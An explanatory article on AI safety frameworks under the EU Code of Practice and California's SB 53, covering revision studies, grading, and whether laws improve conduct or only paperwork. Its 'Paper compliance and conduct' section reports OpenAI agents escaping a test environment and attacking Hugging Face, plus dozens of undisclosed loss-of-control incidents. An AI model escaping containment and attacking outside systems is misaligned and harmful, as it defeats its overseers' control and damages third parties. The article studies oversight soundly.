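A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The EU and California now require the largest developers to have one. The EU does this through the safety chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission says applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act's duties. California's SB 53 requires a framework and offers no alternative.

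The table draws on Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework covers | Which risks are acceptable, when models may reach the highest risk tiers, security measures | Thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, outside evaluations, cybersecurity, response to incidents |
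| Who must receive it | The EU's AI Office | The public, on the developer's website |
| How often the developer reviews it | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| What happens after a change | An update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why the framework changed | Publication within 30 days, with a justification, if the change is material |

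By late 2026, the best-known developers had complied with California's SB 53 at least to the extent of publishing a framework. Zhu found public frameworks from twelve developers, though some of these developers may be too small for the law to cover. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law.

It is much less clear whether developers comply in full, and no regulator seems to have published a finding on it. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Zhu also found no explanation from xAI for any of the four revisions of its framework, including one in June 2026, after SB 53 began to require a justification for material changes. It is unclear whether xAI broke the law, because SB 53 does not define a material change.

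### Grading the frameworks

Outside reviewers have started to grade developers' frameworks. In what Zhu describes as the most thorough assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Such grades resemble a leximetric index applied to company policies instead of laws, and they share its main limitation. They assess the text, so a developer can raise its grade by improving the document without doing any more safety testing.

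A grade also describes only the version that the reviewers read. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Among the commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure makes the revisions look worse than they were because it leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to just under half.

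For 64% of the material changes in revisions that came with an explanation, the developer did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the explanation did not even mention the general topic. Weakened commitments went unexplained more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%).

Google DeepMind once defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research compared with "2020–2024 rates", and gave a doubling as an example. A later version refers only to "historical rates", which is much harder to check, yet DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

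The share of changes without a clear explanation did not fall after SB 53 took effect. It was 60% in three earlier revisions and 67% in five later ones, though Zhu says these are too few revisions to support a causal claim.

All these figures depend on coding by Claude models. Zhu checked the coding, but no second person coded the texts independently. The models' codes often differed on whether an explanation was full or partial, but rarely on whether it mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

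Zhu's collection includes 43 versions of the frameworks. Researchers could grade all of them against the same criteria to build panel data that start before the first of these laws. This would show whether the documents improved, but not which law caused any improvement.

### Which law deserves the credit

The twelve developers published their frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary safety commitments. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces a passage of SB 53 stating that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. An indicator that recorded only whether a developer had a framework would hardly have changed when the law took effect.

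The law may still have mattered, because voluntary commitments can erode. If some developers would otherwise have withdrawn their frameworks by 2027, a law that kept all the frameworks online would have an effect, but the data would show no change. Researchers could test for this by checking whether developers outside the law's scope abandon their frameworks more often.

The overlap between laws is harder to deal with. If a developer publishes one framework for the whole world, there is no version unaffected by either law to use as a comparison, which is an extreme case of spillover. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers also took effect within about a year of each other. A developer that rewrote its framework in mid-2026 could have been responding to any of these, or to customers, investors or its own latest model.

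Researchers can sometimes use a document's wording to credit individual clauses to a law with some confidence, even when they cannot credit the whole document to that law. Anthropic's compliance framework promises to publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, in nearly the same words as SB 53, so this promise very likely comes from the Californian law. But the framework also promises a changelog, which the EU Code requires and SB 53 does not.

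### Paper compliance and conduct

A company can publish everything the law requires and still behave unsafely. OpenAI had a published framework in July 2026, when hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the state filed against OpenAI in November.

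The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, outsiders knew of at most a third of the incidents. One company's failures show that the existence of a framework is a poor measure of safety, but not that frameworks are useless, since OpenAI might have had more incidents without one.

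How much an outsider can verify varies greatly from one practice to another.

| Practice | What an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Whether it exists and how its text has changed | Whether staff follow it |
| Posting a bias audit | Whether the audit is online and complete | Whether an employer without an audit uses a covered tool |
| Labelling AI content | Whether a label is visible | Whether unlabelled content came from AI |
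| Testing a model before release | What the developer reports, and how the released model behaves | Tests that the developer ran but did not report |
| Containing models during internal tests | Very little | Most failures, unless a victim, employee or investigator reveals them |

A study that relies on public documents will mostly measure the practices near the top of the table, but the practices most closely related to catastrophic risk are near the bottom. The study may therefore credit a law with improving safety when the law has only improved paperwork.

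Legislators can make some hidden practices easier to check. Colorado requires AI-generated election deepfakes to carry metadata that identifies the tool and the time of creation. If campaigns comply, researchers will depend less on detectors, but a campaign that wants to deceive voters can leave the metadata out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so employees can more safely report a developer that ignores its own framework. Their reports could expose individual violations, but measuring how common violations are would require random audits of developers' internal tests, like those that could check incident reporting.
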